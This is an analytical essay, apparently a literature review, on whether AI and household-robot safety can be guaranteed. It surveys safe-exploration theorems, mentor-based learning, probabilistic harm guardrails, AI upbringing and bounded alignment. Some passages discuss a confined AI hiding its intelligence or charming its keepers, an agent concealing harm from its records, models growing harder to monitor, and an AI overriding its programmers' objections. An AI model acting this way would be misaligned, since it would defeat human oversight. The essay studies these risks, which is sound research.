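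2. The machinery varies. Its parts wear differently, its programs learn different things and its copies contain faults.
3. Variants whose effects help to secure the conditions that machines need will last longer and become more common.
4. Those conditions differ from the ones that people need.
5. No control system can detect and correct all the effects that the machinery has on the world.
6. The machinery therefore changes the world, in the end, into one where people cannot live.

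Oxygen illustrates the fourth step. People need it, but it corrodes metal. If a factory happened to leak nitrogen into its halls, its machines might last longer, and its design might spread for that reason, even if no machine had the goal of reducing oxygen. Giving every machine good goals at the start would therefore not be enough, because selection could still spread such designs. This differs from Omohundro's argument, in which an agent protects itself because doing so serves its goals.

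Selection needs variation that passes from one generation to the next, and engineers can remove much of it. A 256-bit checksum misses a random copying error about once in 10^77 times, so machines could copy their original software almost perfectly, which no organism can do with its genes. But Landry and Ellen's second step covers more than copying errors. Two robots with identical code learn different things in different homes, as their makers intend. If robots pass on what they have learned, selection can act on those differences too.

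Only the fifth step lacks a proof. No controller can correct all the effects of anything, even a simple object, but people only need one that corrects enough of them. A thermostat keeps a room warm without modelling every draught, because it measures the temperature and responds when it changes. A controller could likewise monitor the oxygen in the air and shut down machinery when the level fell, without tracing the cause.

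Suppose ten new harmful machines arise each year, each one produces copies at a rate of 0.5 a year, and inspectors remove each one at a rate of 2.5 a year. The expected number of harmful machines then settles at 10/(2.5 − 0.5), or 5, so the harm persists without continuing to grow. To reach their conclusion, Landry and Ellen would have to show that under every possible system of control, the rate of removal must eventually fall below the rate of spread, or that even a few harmful machines would be fatal.

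There are reasons to fear the first of these. Selection favours variants that inspectors overlook, and if the inspectors are machines, selection acts on them too. The danger may also lie in something nobody thought to measure. These problems make permanent control of self-sufficient machinery look difficult, and they are a good argument against building it. They don't prove that control must fail, and they don't apply to a robot whose motors and chips come from a factory that people run.

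### Vulnerability as a basis for care

Some neuroscientists hope that the need to survive could make machines kinder. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the age of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio propose robots that regulate their own bodies, as animals keep their temperature and blood sugar within limits, a process called homeostasis. Such a robot would have something at stake in what it does, and might have an equivalent of feelings. Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues take the idea further in *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023). They worry that a machine that recognises people's emotions without sharing them would resemble a sociopath, and argue that artificial empathy needs vulnerability.

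Both papers make proposals, and neither reports a robot that came to care about anyone. Froese and Ziemke describe an experiment by Di Paolo that tests a small part of the idea. He evolved simulated robots to approach lights while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within a set range. When a neuron left that range, its incoming connections changed until it returned. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right light sensors, so the robots steered away from the lights. In some robots this disturbed the neurons, the connections changed, and the robots eventually approached the lights again, although they had never met this fault while evolving. Homeostasis can thus restore a useful behaviour after an unexpected disruption.

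But Froese and Ziemke point out that the connection between inner stability and good behaviour was largely arbitrary. The neurons could also have stabilised while the robot kept avoiding the light. Empathy could have the same problem. If the sound of a crying child disturbed the robot's inner stability, the robot could restore it by comforting the child, or by going into another room and shutting the door. People sometimes do the latter even though they are all vulnerable themselves.

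To make the robot help, its makers would have to tie its welfare to the child's and not just to the noise. Suppose the robot acts to maximise its own welfare plus *k* times the child's. If the child slips under the bathwater, a rescue might save 0.9 units of the child's welfare but reduce the robot's own by 0.6, because the water will ruin its electronics. The robot will go in only if 0.9*k* is greater than 0.6, so *k* must be above two-thirds. The makers would have to choose *k*, which makes concern for the child an assigned end after all. The threshold is so high because the robot is vulnerable; a waterproof robot with nothing to lose would pull the child out for any *k* above zero.

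## What learning theory can guarantee for a general learner

A robot with good goals still has to find out how its actions affect the world. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent does this by acting and observing rewards, which are numbers that measure how well it is doing. Most theorems about such agents assume that they can try everything often enough to learn what works, but trying everything would be dangerous in a house with a gas cooker and a small child.

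### Exploring in a world with traps

A trap is a state, such as destruction or irreversible harm, from which no later action can recover. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds and two actions. In the first world, one action earns a reward of 1 each time, and the other leads to a state where the reward is permanently 0. In the second, the actions have the opposite effects. An agent has no evidence about which world it is in before its first move, so every algorithm does badly in at least one of them.

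Researchers usually avoid the problem by assuming either that the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake, or that someone periodically returns it to its starting state, as in a video game. Others compare the agent only with the best it could do from wherever it has ended up. By that standard, an agent in a trap is doing perfectly well, because nothing it does makes any difference. None of this helps the makers of a household robot, because some of the harm it could do, such as scalding a child, can't be undone.

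Even one unknown action is enough to bring exploration into conflict with safety. Suppose the robot finds an unlabelled switch in the cellar that would in fact destroy it. At step *t* it presses the switch with probability 1/(*t* + 1), so it becomes less and less likely to try. Its chance of surviving the first *n* steps is

1/2 × 2/3 × … × *n*/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 1),

which is 1% after 99 steps and tends to zero. If it presses with probability 1/(*t* + 1)² instead, the chance is (*n* + 2)/(2(*n* + 1)), which tends to one half. But the robot then stops exploring after finitely many tries. Even if the switch were harmless, the robot would press it only about 0.64 times on average in its entire future. If the switch controlled the heating, there would be an even chance that the robot never found out.

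A cleverer schedule can't avoid this. If the tries are independent, the robot's chance of survival tends to zero if and only if the probabilities of trying add up to infinity, and they must add up to infinity for the robot to be certain to keep trying indefinitely.

### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a general version of this result for agents that are guaranteed to be "asymptotically optimal". The value of an agent's policy is its expected future reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, with later rewards usually counting for less. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, this value approaches the best possible value from the agent's current position. Past mistakes, including falling into a trap, therefore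 do not count against the agent.

The theorem also assumes "No Heaven", meaning that the agent's value in its real environment never gets arbitrarily close to 1. Under these assumptions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, after some time, the agent no longer keeps meeting a recognisable situation in which some fixed course of action would have at least a certain chance of causing it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, and note that even a pen gives people the capacity to destroy themselves, as mental hospitals know.

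The proof uses imaginary rewards. Suppose the robot has pressed the switch nine times and gained nothing. There is a computable environment that has matched the real one exactly so far but will give the maximum reward for ever after the tenth press. Nothing the robot has observed rules this environment out. If it never presses again, it will miss the maximum reward for ever in that environment, so it is not asymptotically optimal there. It must therefore press a tenth time, and by the same reasoning an eleventh. (The No Heaven assumption is needed because an agent that already received nearly the maximum reward would lose nothing by ignoring the switch.)

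An asymptotically optimal agent therefore tries every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these courses of action has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving *N* tries is at most (1 − ε)^*N*, which tends to zero as *N* grows. Cohen and colleagues prove a similar result for agents whose value approaches the optimum only on average over time.

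The theorem applies to any agent, with or without a body, that chooses actions, observes rewards and cannot exclude any computable environment in advance, provided that it meets the standard of optimality. For a program that trades shares, the event could be bankruptcy. Of the mathematical results that people cite against guarantees, this one bears most directly on general learners, because the agent's openness to every computable environment leads it into danger.

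However, the theorem still leaves makers several ways to limit harm. An event can become inaccessible for good reasons. If a governor keeps the robot from ever moving hot water near a person, scalding by the robot is inaccessible from the start, and the theorem holds without anyone being hurt. The theorem also sets no timescale. If the robot presses the switch at step *t* with probability 1/(*t* + 10 billion), it will certainly be destroyed eventually, but its chance of surviving *n* steps is 10 billion/(*n* + 10 billion). At one step a second for eight hours a day, ten years is about 105 million steps, so the robot has about a 99% chance of lasting that long.

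Most importantly, nobody has to build an asymptotically optimal agent. AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent, is not one, because it may decide that further exploration isn't worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or else gives nothing forever. A Bayesian agent tries the second action early. But if it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. One more test would then have an expected value of less than 0.46, compared with 0.5 for the first action, so the agent stops testing and would never discover rewards that began at step 150.

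Under the theorem, no agent can be guaranteed both to become optimal eventually in every computable world and to stay safe in a world where disaster remains possible. Makers who want safety therefore have to accept a weaker guarantee of competence.

### Delegating to a mentor

An agent can learn about danger without experiencing it if it has help from someone who already knows about the danger. In Kosoy's setting, the agent can delegate any single action to an advisor and then observe what the advisor did and what happened. In every state, the advisor must avoid any action that destroys long-term value, and must take a long-term optimal action with probability greater than some fixed ε. The second condition is easy to meet, since an advisor who acts at random is good enough where there are no traps and only a few actions.

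The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the world and the advisor. From time to time it picks a hypothesis at random, according to how probable it now considers each one, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks the hypotheses it hasn't yet discarded. If the advisor would never take that action under at least one of them, the agent delegates to the advisor. This works because the advisor never enters a trap, so anything it might do is safe.

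Let *H* be roughly the number of steps over which the agent values reward. Kosoy proves that the share of achievable reward the agent loses is at most proportional to *H*^(−1/4), and that the number of delegations grows only as *H*^(1/4). For 100 million steps, or about ten years of household work, *H*^(−1/4) is 0.01 and *H*^(1/4) is 100.

However, the bound on lost reward includes a factor of *N*^1.5, where *N* is the number of hypotheses. For 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000 and the bound is 10 times the total reward, which provides no assurance because an agent can't lose more than the total. Reducing the bound to 1% would require *H* to be 10^20 even if all the other factors were 1. At one step a second, that is more than 200 times the age of the universe. The bound covers the worst case, so a real agent might learn much faster, but its makers couldn't cite the theorem as a reason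 to expect this.

Kosoy's result also requires a finite number of states, but a robot never sees exactly the same kitchen twice. Cohen and colleagues drop this requirement with an agent called Mentee, which considers every computable environment and leaves all its exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. Because it starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of deferring tends to zero. In the long run, it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position.

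In simulation, Mentee moved around a grid of 100 squares, some with rewards and some with traps that gave a heavy penalty for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Mentee's exploration is safe, but when it acts on its own beliefs, it may still walk into a trap because it has generalised badly.

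### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020) address that weakness in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent gives a probability to each of a countable set of world models. It takes the most probable models until together they cover a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models. It defers to the mentor if the mentor seems likely to do much better than that result, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

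For any event that has never happened, let *w* be the agent's prior probability for a particular false model, in which the world is exactly as it really is except that all reward stops for ever once the event occurs. Until the event happens, no observation can count against this model any more than against the truth. If β is high enough, the model therefore stays among those the agent considers, and the agent avoids the event or defers. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is then at most

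(1 − β)/*w*.

If *w* is one in a million and the makers want this probability below 1%, then 1 − β must be less than one in 100 million, so the agent has to plan for nearly everything it thinks possible.

This bound covers the agent's whole life, and the makers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. That is valuable in a home, where nobody can list every use of a screwdriver. Preventing the event still requires a mentor who won't cause it, since the theorem doesn't limit what the mentor does. The true environment must also be among the agent's models, and those models must be powerful enough to detect the event. As with Mentee, the agent's long-run reward is at least as high as the mentor's and its probability of asking tends to zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no rate for either. They also acknowledge that the calculations are intractable for any powerful version of the agent.

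A pessimistic agent doesn't distinguish harmful novelties from harmless ones. The same inequality applies to scalding the child and to opening the new dishwasher, if both are equally simple to describe. A sufficiently pessimistic robot would leave the first use of every appliance to the family, which is safe but makes the robot less of a general learner. The agent also doesn't become a copy of its mentor. If a mentor chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, and one yields twice the reward, the agent will come to choose the more rewarding action more than half the time.

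### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, try to design an agent that doesn't need to reason about whole worlds. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. It never learns how risky an action was, because in real life people see only whether a catastrophe occurred.

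They first prove that help is not enough in general. If the share of steps in which the agent asks for help tends to zero, there are cases in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Knowing the safe action in one section does not help in the next. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million steps learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. About half its guesses are wrong, and although each wrong guess adds little risk, together they leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through all million steps without a catastrophe.

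Their positive result needs two kinds of regularity. The first is "local generalisation", the assumption that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let μ(*x*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action *a* in situation *x*, and let π be the mentor's policy. For some number *L* and all situations *x* and *x*′,

|μ(*x*, π(*x*)) − μ(*x*, π(*x*′))| ≤ *L* × (the distance between *x* and *x*′).

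The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent uses a standard learning method to predict the mentor's action, and asks the mentor for help when the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the predicted action. If the agent acts without asking and is wrong, it adds a risk of at most *L* times the permitted distance.

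Over a planned lifetime of *T* steps, with situations described by *n* numbers, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is lower than the mentor's by at most a constant times *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)) log *T*. The number of questions it asks grows roughly as *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)). Both the total extra risk and the share of steps with a question therefore tend to zero as *T* grows. The mentor need not be optimal, but Plaut and colleagues think dangerous applications should have one who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they think it may be better to avoid the application.

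How fast the risk falls depends heavily on *n*. Over 100 million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, an agent with *n* = 1 has an extra risk of about 0.2% and asks about 4.6 million questions, or 1,300 a day for ten years. With *n* = 10, which is barely enough numbers to describe the position of a robot's arms, the extra risk is about 42% and the agent asks on nearly two-thirds of all steps. Halving that risk would require a lifetime about two million times longer.

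The 2024 paper covers only the avoidance of catastrophe and leaves open whether an agent can also earn a high reward when some actions are irreversible. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that it can in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They compare the agent's total reward with the mentor's from the same starting state, so an agent that gets stuck in a trap gets no credit for acting well inside it. Under assumptions like the 2024 paper's about the mentor and about similar situations, the agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks for help both tend to zero, even with infinitely many states and no resets. The number of dimensions is still in the exponent. The guarantee is also weaker than Kosoy's in one respect, because it ensures only that the agent matches the mentor, whereas Kosoy's agent can approach the best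 possible reward with a mediocre but safe advisor.

### A bound on the probability of harm

Some methods use no mentor while the agent is running. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates an upper limit on the risk of each proposed action and rejects the action if that limit is too high. The estimate draws on several theories, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. An average of the theories' risk estimates may be too low if the right theory has little weight. The highest estimate is always high enough, but a guardrail that took every far-fetched theory into account would reject almost everything.

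Their compromise accounts for how plausible each theory is. For each theory τ, let *P*(τ) be its probability given the data, and *f*(τ) the probability of harm it predicts for the proposed action. The guardrail finds the theory with the largest *P*(τ)*f*(τ) and uses that theory's *f*(τ) as the limit.

Suppose a robot is about to move a glass dish from the freezer to a hot oven. One theory, which has a 60% probability of being right, predicts a 0.1% chance of injury. The other, which has a 40% probability, predicts that the dish will shatter, with a 30% chance of injury. Multiplying each theory's probability by its predicted chance of injury gives 0.0006 and 0.12. The second product is larger, so the guardrail takes 30% as the upper limit on the risk and rejects the action. Averaging the two predictions by probability would give about 12%, which is too low if the second theory is right.

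Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough independent observations from the same source, this limit is at least as high as the true probability of harm. By then the true theory is the most probable one. The chosen theory's product is at least as large as the true theory's, and its probability is no higher, so its *f* must be at least as large. The proof requires a countable set of theories that make different predictions about the data, and the true theory must have a prior probability above zero.

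The theorem does not give the number of observations needed. Suppose the shattering theory is true but has a probability of only 0.1% so far. The products are then about 0.001 for the harmless theory and 0.0003 for the true one, so the guardrail puts the upper limit on risk at 0.1% when the real risk is 30%. More data would correct this only if the theories disagreed about it, as they would about a manufacturer's tests on cold glass. A robot that had only washed dishes could not tell which theory was right.

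If the true theory has a prior probability of zero, no amount of data can raise that probability, so the error may be permanent. The guardrail then relies on the theories that best predict the data, which may be badly wrong about harm. If no theory in the set includes carbon monoxide, the limit for bringing a lit barbecue indoors could stay low however many evenings the robot observes.

Data from a working robot are also not independent, because its actions influence them. Bengio and colleagues derive further bounds for that case. These bounds hold with some probability, and those more likely to hold are generally looser. They leave open how to collect data about harm. They also note that an agent might steer the world into states where harm occurs but is not recorded, much as a robot could follow a rule to keep a smoke alarm silent by removing the alarm's battery.

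### A mentor for the household robot

Most of these assumptions are plausible in a home some of the time. The family can act as mentors. If the mother would never bring a barbecue indoors, a robot that respects her precedents won't either, even if it never learns why. This is one advantage of demonstrations over supervision. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person watching a machine may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that the same person would never have carried out. But demonstrations protect only against dangers the family knows about. If nobody in the house has heard of carbon monoxide, the mentor may bring the barbecue in. The family has also never had to deal with the robot's battery leaking.

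The theorems also assume that the mentor acts in the same step in which the agent asks for help, before anything else changes. A robot moving at 2 metres a second covers 6 metres if the father takes three seconds to look up and answer. It could stop and wait, which is safe in an empty corridor but not when it is holding a hot pan with nowhere to put it down. It must therefore notice that a situation is unfamiliar while waiting is still safe, and none of these results covers that. The father may also be asleep or at work and unable to answer.

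A fixed set of hypotheses is the hardest assumption to reconcile with a general learner. Kosoy's list is finite, so it will leave out most of what can happen in a house. Cohen and Hutter can include every computable model, but then nobody can do the calculations. Plaut and colleagues need only a way to measure how far a new situation is from familiar ones, not a model of the world. But if the robot measures distance by appearance, a child under a blanket will be very close to a pile of laundry, and the robot will pick up the child without asking. A better measure would put the two far apart, but the robot would have to detect the child first.

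The robot's changing goals, however, barely weaken the mentor guarantees. In the 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues, the rule for asking the mentor doesn't depend on any reward, so the bound holds whatever other goals the robot has, as long as it keeps following the rule. The theorems also allow for agents that learn throughout their lives. But they require the learning algorithm itself to stay fixed, and the household robot can rewrite parts of its own planner. Its makers could put the rule for asking in a separate component that the robot can't alter, as they would with a governor.

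That component would still need a measure of similarity. Suppose the robot reorganises its concepts and merges its skills for pouring milk and bleach into one skill for white liquids in bottles. If the asking rule uses the new concepts, it will classify bleach as familiar, and the robot will stop asking about it. The makers could give the rule its own fixed measure and still let the planner's concepts change. They would then have to choose the measure before delivery, and it would have to work for everything the family will ever bring home.

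## Safety by upbringing, design and testing instead of proof

Before delivery, the makers of the household robot can't determine everything it will need to know. They could instead deliver a robot that knows very little and bring it up. Bieger and colleagues call education the best hope of a safe AGI. They take up Alan Turing's 1950 suggestion that engineers build a machine like a child's mind and teach it. They think developers will have little choice, because programming even a child's knowledge by hand is close to impossible.

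Developers would start with a weak, ignorant system and control what it experiences, for example by keeping it in a virtual world. They would watch for signs that it was radically improving itself, gathering resources or learning about warfare, and let it develop only as far as they felt comfortable. What they saw would help them improve the design before going further. They would also teach it peaceful ways to reach its goals, on the theory that an AI is unlikely to consider using skills it has never practised.

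People often object that a confined AI would charm its keepers or hide how intelligent it was. Bieger and colleagues reply that a system at the level of a baby can't do either. This is a good answer only while the system remains at that level. Developers therefore have to stop before it learns to hide things, which is the skill they are least likely to notice.

Bieger and colleagues also doubt that a grown AI would attack people. It would know that it makes mistakes, that a failed attempt could lead to its own destruction, and that even gathering information might reveal its intentions. It also could not be sure that no stronger AI existed. The AI has these reasons for caution only while it thinks it might lose. They don't apply to harm it causes through ignorance, as when the robot brings the barbecue indoors.

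### Whether danger shows early

The plan depends on the AI growing gradually enough for people to intervene. Bieger and colleagues note that even the most extreme predictions don't have an AI going from harmless to a threat to humanity in a single step. But they also give an example of a very large step. A system that can both read and use the internet can acquire vast amounts of knowledge, so gaining the second of these abilities makes a sudden difference, and the family might give the robot internet access without much thought.

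Developers can at least see that step and refuse to take it. Jumps inside the learner are harder to control. In the comments on the dialogue between Muehlhauser and Wang, one reader suggested that if analysis of a program's code showed that it needed at least 35 minutes to surpass a person, someone could safely run it for 30. Another replied that such estimates describe the average program and might fail for a "Michelangelo of recursive self-improvement". He recommended running it for one minute and then studying the result carefully. Both agreed that people would first need to work out what self-improvement is and how to measure it.

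How often developers need to inspect the system depends on how fast its abilities grow. If they inspect it monthly and its abilities double every month, it will be twice as capable at each inspection as at the one before. If its abilities double every day, it will be about a billion times as capable.

Someone also has to recognise the danger when they see it. The same commenter imagined monkeys who keep a man in a cave to make them better food and toys. They threaten him whenever he approaches the entrance, but see nothing wrong when he sits quietly at the back building a machine gun from spare parts. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from InfoCom, describes a similar difficulty at OpenAI, the American AI developer, which has found that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Bieger and colleagues' claim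 that danger "should not be difficult to detect" concerns the earliest stage, while OpenAI's evidence concerns a much later one. Both may be true, in which case developers would become less able to detect the danger as it grew.

Today's most capable systems also lack the infancy that the plan relies on. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text before anyone begins to teach it how to behave. If the makers build the household robot around such a model, it will contain information about warfare and poisons before it has any experience of a home.

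### The human precedent

Wang told Muehlhauser that controlling an AI's experience would probably be the main way to make it safe, but that "even that cannot guarantee safety". He didn't expect anyone to prove a theory of AI education in advance. He thought researchers would learn most of it from baby AGIs, as parents learn from their children.

One reader found this alarming. He wrote that people are terrible at educating children, who routinely grow up to be awful. An AGI would also lack the familiar drives and physical limits that make most adults predictable. Another reader answered that children on average become average people, who are not Genghis Khan, and that an AI only has to be as good as that. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with superhuman power. The reply was that nobody fears exceptionally intelligent people. That doesn't answer the question, because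 exceptionally intelligent people still need sleep, have two hands and live among others who can stop them.

A better reply in the same discussion was that developers, unlike parents, can monitor an AI's thoughts, raise it in a controlled virtual world and copy the designs that turn out well. Copying could help a great deal. If 5% of upbringings go wrong and a final examination catches nine in ten of the failures, only about 0.5% of the robots that pass are bad. A robot chosen from those that passed will probably be good, but if it is bad, every family gets a copy of it. The copies will also keep learning, and the examination didn't cover what they learn later.

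### Minai's case for bounded alignment

In the position paper *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that people should expect no more of AGI than they expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals. Under his standard, bounded alignment, an agent's behaviour must almost always be acceptable to almost everyone it deals with or affects, but need not be the best possible. He models the term on "bounded rationality", the idea that real decision-makers settle for good-enough options because their knowledge and time are limited.

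Minai starts with the attributes of a submissive agent, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, which he calls S-attributes. They make an agent safe but don't enable it to do anything difficult. Nobody can state an objective so completely that it excludes every harmful way of achieving it, and unforeseen situations constantly arise, so the agent must work out its own subgoals and methods as it goes. For that it needs performance attributes, or P-attributes. He lists thirteen, including autonomy, self-motivation, creativity, imagination and lifelong learning, and says that even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need all of them.

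The conflict arises because the P-attributes also enable an agent to deceive, disobey and do harm. For example, a robot attendant that can imagine how a patient might fall can also imagine which lie would keep the patient in bed. Lifelong learning may also gradually erase any good behaviour installed at the factory. Minai concludes that making an agent useful means giving up some safety, and that perfect alignment is impossible even in principle.

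He thinks this trade-off is worse than the one with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Scientists understand those risks well, the technologies have narrow uses that governments can regulate, and a weapon does nothing until somebody uses it. But people will apply AGI to almost everything, and it will act by itself.

Minai is right that a capable agent's safety can't rest on its being unable to do harm. But patients rely on a surgeon not wanting to kill them, even though she has the skill to do so. To rule out perfect alignment in principle, Minai would have to show that no good disposition can survive a lifetime of learning, and he shows only that some may not. Part of his conclusion is also true by definition, because he defines an autonomous agent as one beyond total human control. A governor that stopped a robot from moving a kettle in certain ways would not restrict the robot's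 imagination.

*Error-Correction for AI Safety*, by Aliman, Elands and colleagues including Yampolskiy and Thórisson (of "Safe Baby AGI"), describes a related trade-off. They distinguish systems that can ask what they could have done differently, and why, from systems that can't. The first kind would be impossible to control but might understand people well enough to share values with them. The second is easier to control but understands too little of human morality. They call this "the AI safety paradox" and describe it as a metaphorical formulation, so it is not a theorem. It complicates Minai's account, in which greater ability always reduces safety, because a robot with more understanding might, for example, refuse to lock a door during a fire.

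### Teaching values in stages

Minai offers three principles for bounded alignment. First, people and agents should each be able to form an adequate idea of what the other is thinking, as people can with a dog and to some extent even with a bee. That would make agents easier to instruct and correct. Second, agents should have innate features that make them easier to align, possibly including unchangeable ones that limit or expose bad behaviour before it becomes dangerous. Third, developers should teach agents ethics from the beginning.

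In the third principle, Minai criticises the current practice of training a very capable model on huge amounts of data and then teaching it to behave. He compares this to civilising an adult raised by wolves, except that the model already has vast knowledge. He suspects that bad tendencies survive underneath and may emerge once the agent is in use.

Minai proposes instead that an agent learn values suited to each stage of its growing ability, as owners house-train a puppy before its choices become complicated. The household robot might begin with one slow arm in an empty room and learn to stop when anyone tells it to. It would get wheels only after learning that, and would be given a kettle much later. Minai wants the values to be so deeply embedded that violating them is "mentally intolerable" to the agent.

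His evidence comes from the development of children and animals, and he reports no experiments on machines. Bhatia and colleagues found that language models' opinions change most in early post-training, which offers his view slight support. But later training could still change those opinions, so early values are not necessarily permanent.

One disadvantage of deeply embedded values is that they make a robot hard to correct, for example if it has a strong aversion to leaving the back door unlocked. Under Minai's first principle, agents should accept correction. He grants that even deep alignment may fail under stress or bad influence, as it does in people.

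### How much "almost always" allows

If the robot makes 1,000 choices a day that affect somebody, and 99.99% of them are acceptable, it makes an unacceptable choice about once every ten days, or 365 times in ten years. Most of these would be trivial, such as vacuuming during the child's nap. If one in 10,000 of the unacceptable choices does irreversible harm, the family's risk of such harm is about 3.6% over the ten years. A million such robots would do irreversible harm about ten times a day.

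Minai's standard is based on how often an agent behaves badly, not on how serious the behaviour is. Ignoring severity is tolerable when judging people, partly because one person can do only so much damage before others intervene. But Minai acknowledges that AGI agents may be far more intelligent than people and able to copy their minds easily.

Using identical copies of a robot changes the risk even if the average number of failures stays the same. Suppose 10,000 robots each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day. If they fail independently, there is about one failure a day, and hospitals can cope. If they are identical and any event that makes one fail makes them all fail, then all 10,000 fail on the same day about once every 27 years on average. Robots that learn in different homes will come to behave differently, which makes a simultaneous failure less likely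 but also means that testing one robot reveals less about the others.

Makers could apply different standards to different tasks, accepting "almost always" for tidying and conversation but demanding a proof for a short list of commands that could scald or crush someone. The unchangeable built-in features Minai describes would allow this. "Almost always" is plainly too weak for an agent that nobody could stop after its first serious failure, and Minai doesn't claim otherwise. He concludes that people must either live with the risk or hope that true AGI never arrives.

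### Many weak constraints

Richard Loosemore is much more optimistic about design. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he criticises the story of a superintelligence that tries to maximise human happiness by putting everyone on a dopamine drip. He thinks such stories assume a machine that reasons with explicit statements and picks whatever scores highest on a single measure. He contrasts this with "swarm relaxation", in which a great many small elements, most of which have no clear meaning on their own, adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. The machine's motives would work the same way, so a mistake in one of them would matter little.

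Using many constraints makes a robot much safer if their errors are independent. If 101 constraints decide by majority vote whether the drip is a good plan, and each is independently wrong 30% of the time, the chance that most are wrong is about 1 in 77,000. But a learning robot's constraints come from the same household and the same training, so many may be wrong at the same time. If there is a 1% chance that a shared mistake makes most of them wrong, the risk of a wrong decision is at least 1%, however many constraints the makers add.

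Another drawback of weak constraints is that enough of them together can outweigh any other one. This is useful when the outweighed constraint is mistaken, but "never put bleach in food" should hold even if the robot has a hundred minor reasons to make an exception. Wang's NARS also lets many goals compete, as did the system in which 19 quiet evenings outweighed one fire.

Loosemore's only evidence is that about seven billion swarm relaxation systems, namely people, already exist, whereas nobody has built a general intelligence of the logical kind. This is good reason to think his design can be intelligent but little reason to think it benign, since some people commit murder. Language models, a newer example, are much closer to his design than to a logical machine because they spread what they know across billions of numbers that mean little individually, and they still sometimes deceive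 users. Loosemore could reply that training a network to earn rewards differs from letting constraints settle, but spreading out a system's knowledge has still not been enough to make it honest.

Loosemore also argues that the nanny contradicts itself. It knows that its reasoning can fail, yet when its programmers object to the drip it must answer, in effect, "I don't care." He expects a machine that noticed this conflict to redesign itself as a swarm. But the machine may be uncertain about facts and still be certain about its goal. If its goal is to maximise pleasure, the programmers' protest is evidence about what they wanted, but has little bearing on whether the drip produces pleasure. The protest would be evidence of a mistake if the goal were to do what the programmers intended, so his argument works for a machine that already has roughly the right goal.

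### Nine ways to improve the odds

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) think nobody can guarantee that an advanced AGI will be Friendly. In *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, they look for ways to make Friendliness significantly more likely than not. They were developing OpenCog, an AGI system whose code anyone can read and change.

Several of their nine ways resemble an upbringing. Developers should give the system every kind of ethical ability, from following arguments about justice to sensing another person's distress. They should teach these abilities in stages, because an AGI that hasn't learned to share won't benefit from a lecture on the abstract nature of justice. Its teachers should visibly follow their own principles, because it will notice if they don't. It should have stable top-level goals, and its first rounds of self-improvement should be slow and involve many people.

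The other ways concern the world around the machine. Goertzel and Pitt would connect the machine closely to the internet and its users, and build online tools that help people with opposing views agree on the machine's values. They would create a community of AGIs able to correct a member that went wrong, though they concede this would fail if one suddenly became far more powerful than the rest. They want the theory of AGI ethics to advance together with the software. They also recommend building advanced AGI soon, while slow computers and crude tools still keep the pace of development manageable.

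Goertzel and Pitt disagree with the other proposals on two points. Minai wants agents to resemble people and animals more closely, but Goertzel and Pitt prefer to depart from the human system of goals because people with unchecked power often abuse it. They add that human empathy has roots in infancy, touch and breathing together, none of which a metal robot shares. Their advice about the internet, which they admit is nearly the opposite of confining an AI, also conflicts with Bieger and colleagues' wish to prevent sudden gains in knowledge.

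They report no results. They planned to have human players teach OpenCog characters in a game world, and they write that the amount of bias their methods can achieve seems impossible to estimate. This is a serious weakness in a proposal to improve the odds of a good outcome, because an improvement could mean raising the chance from 50% to 51% or from 50% to 99%.

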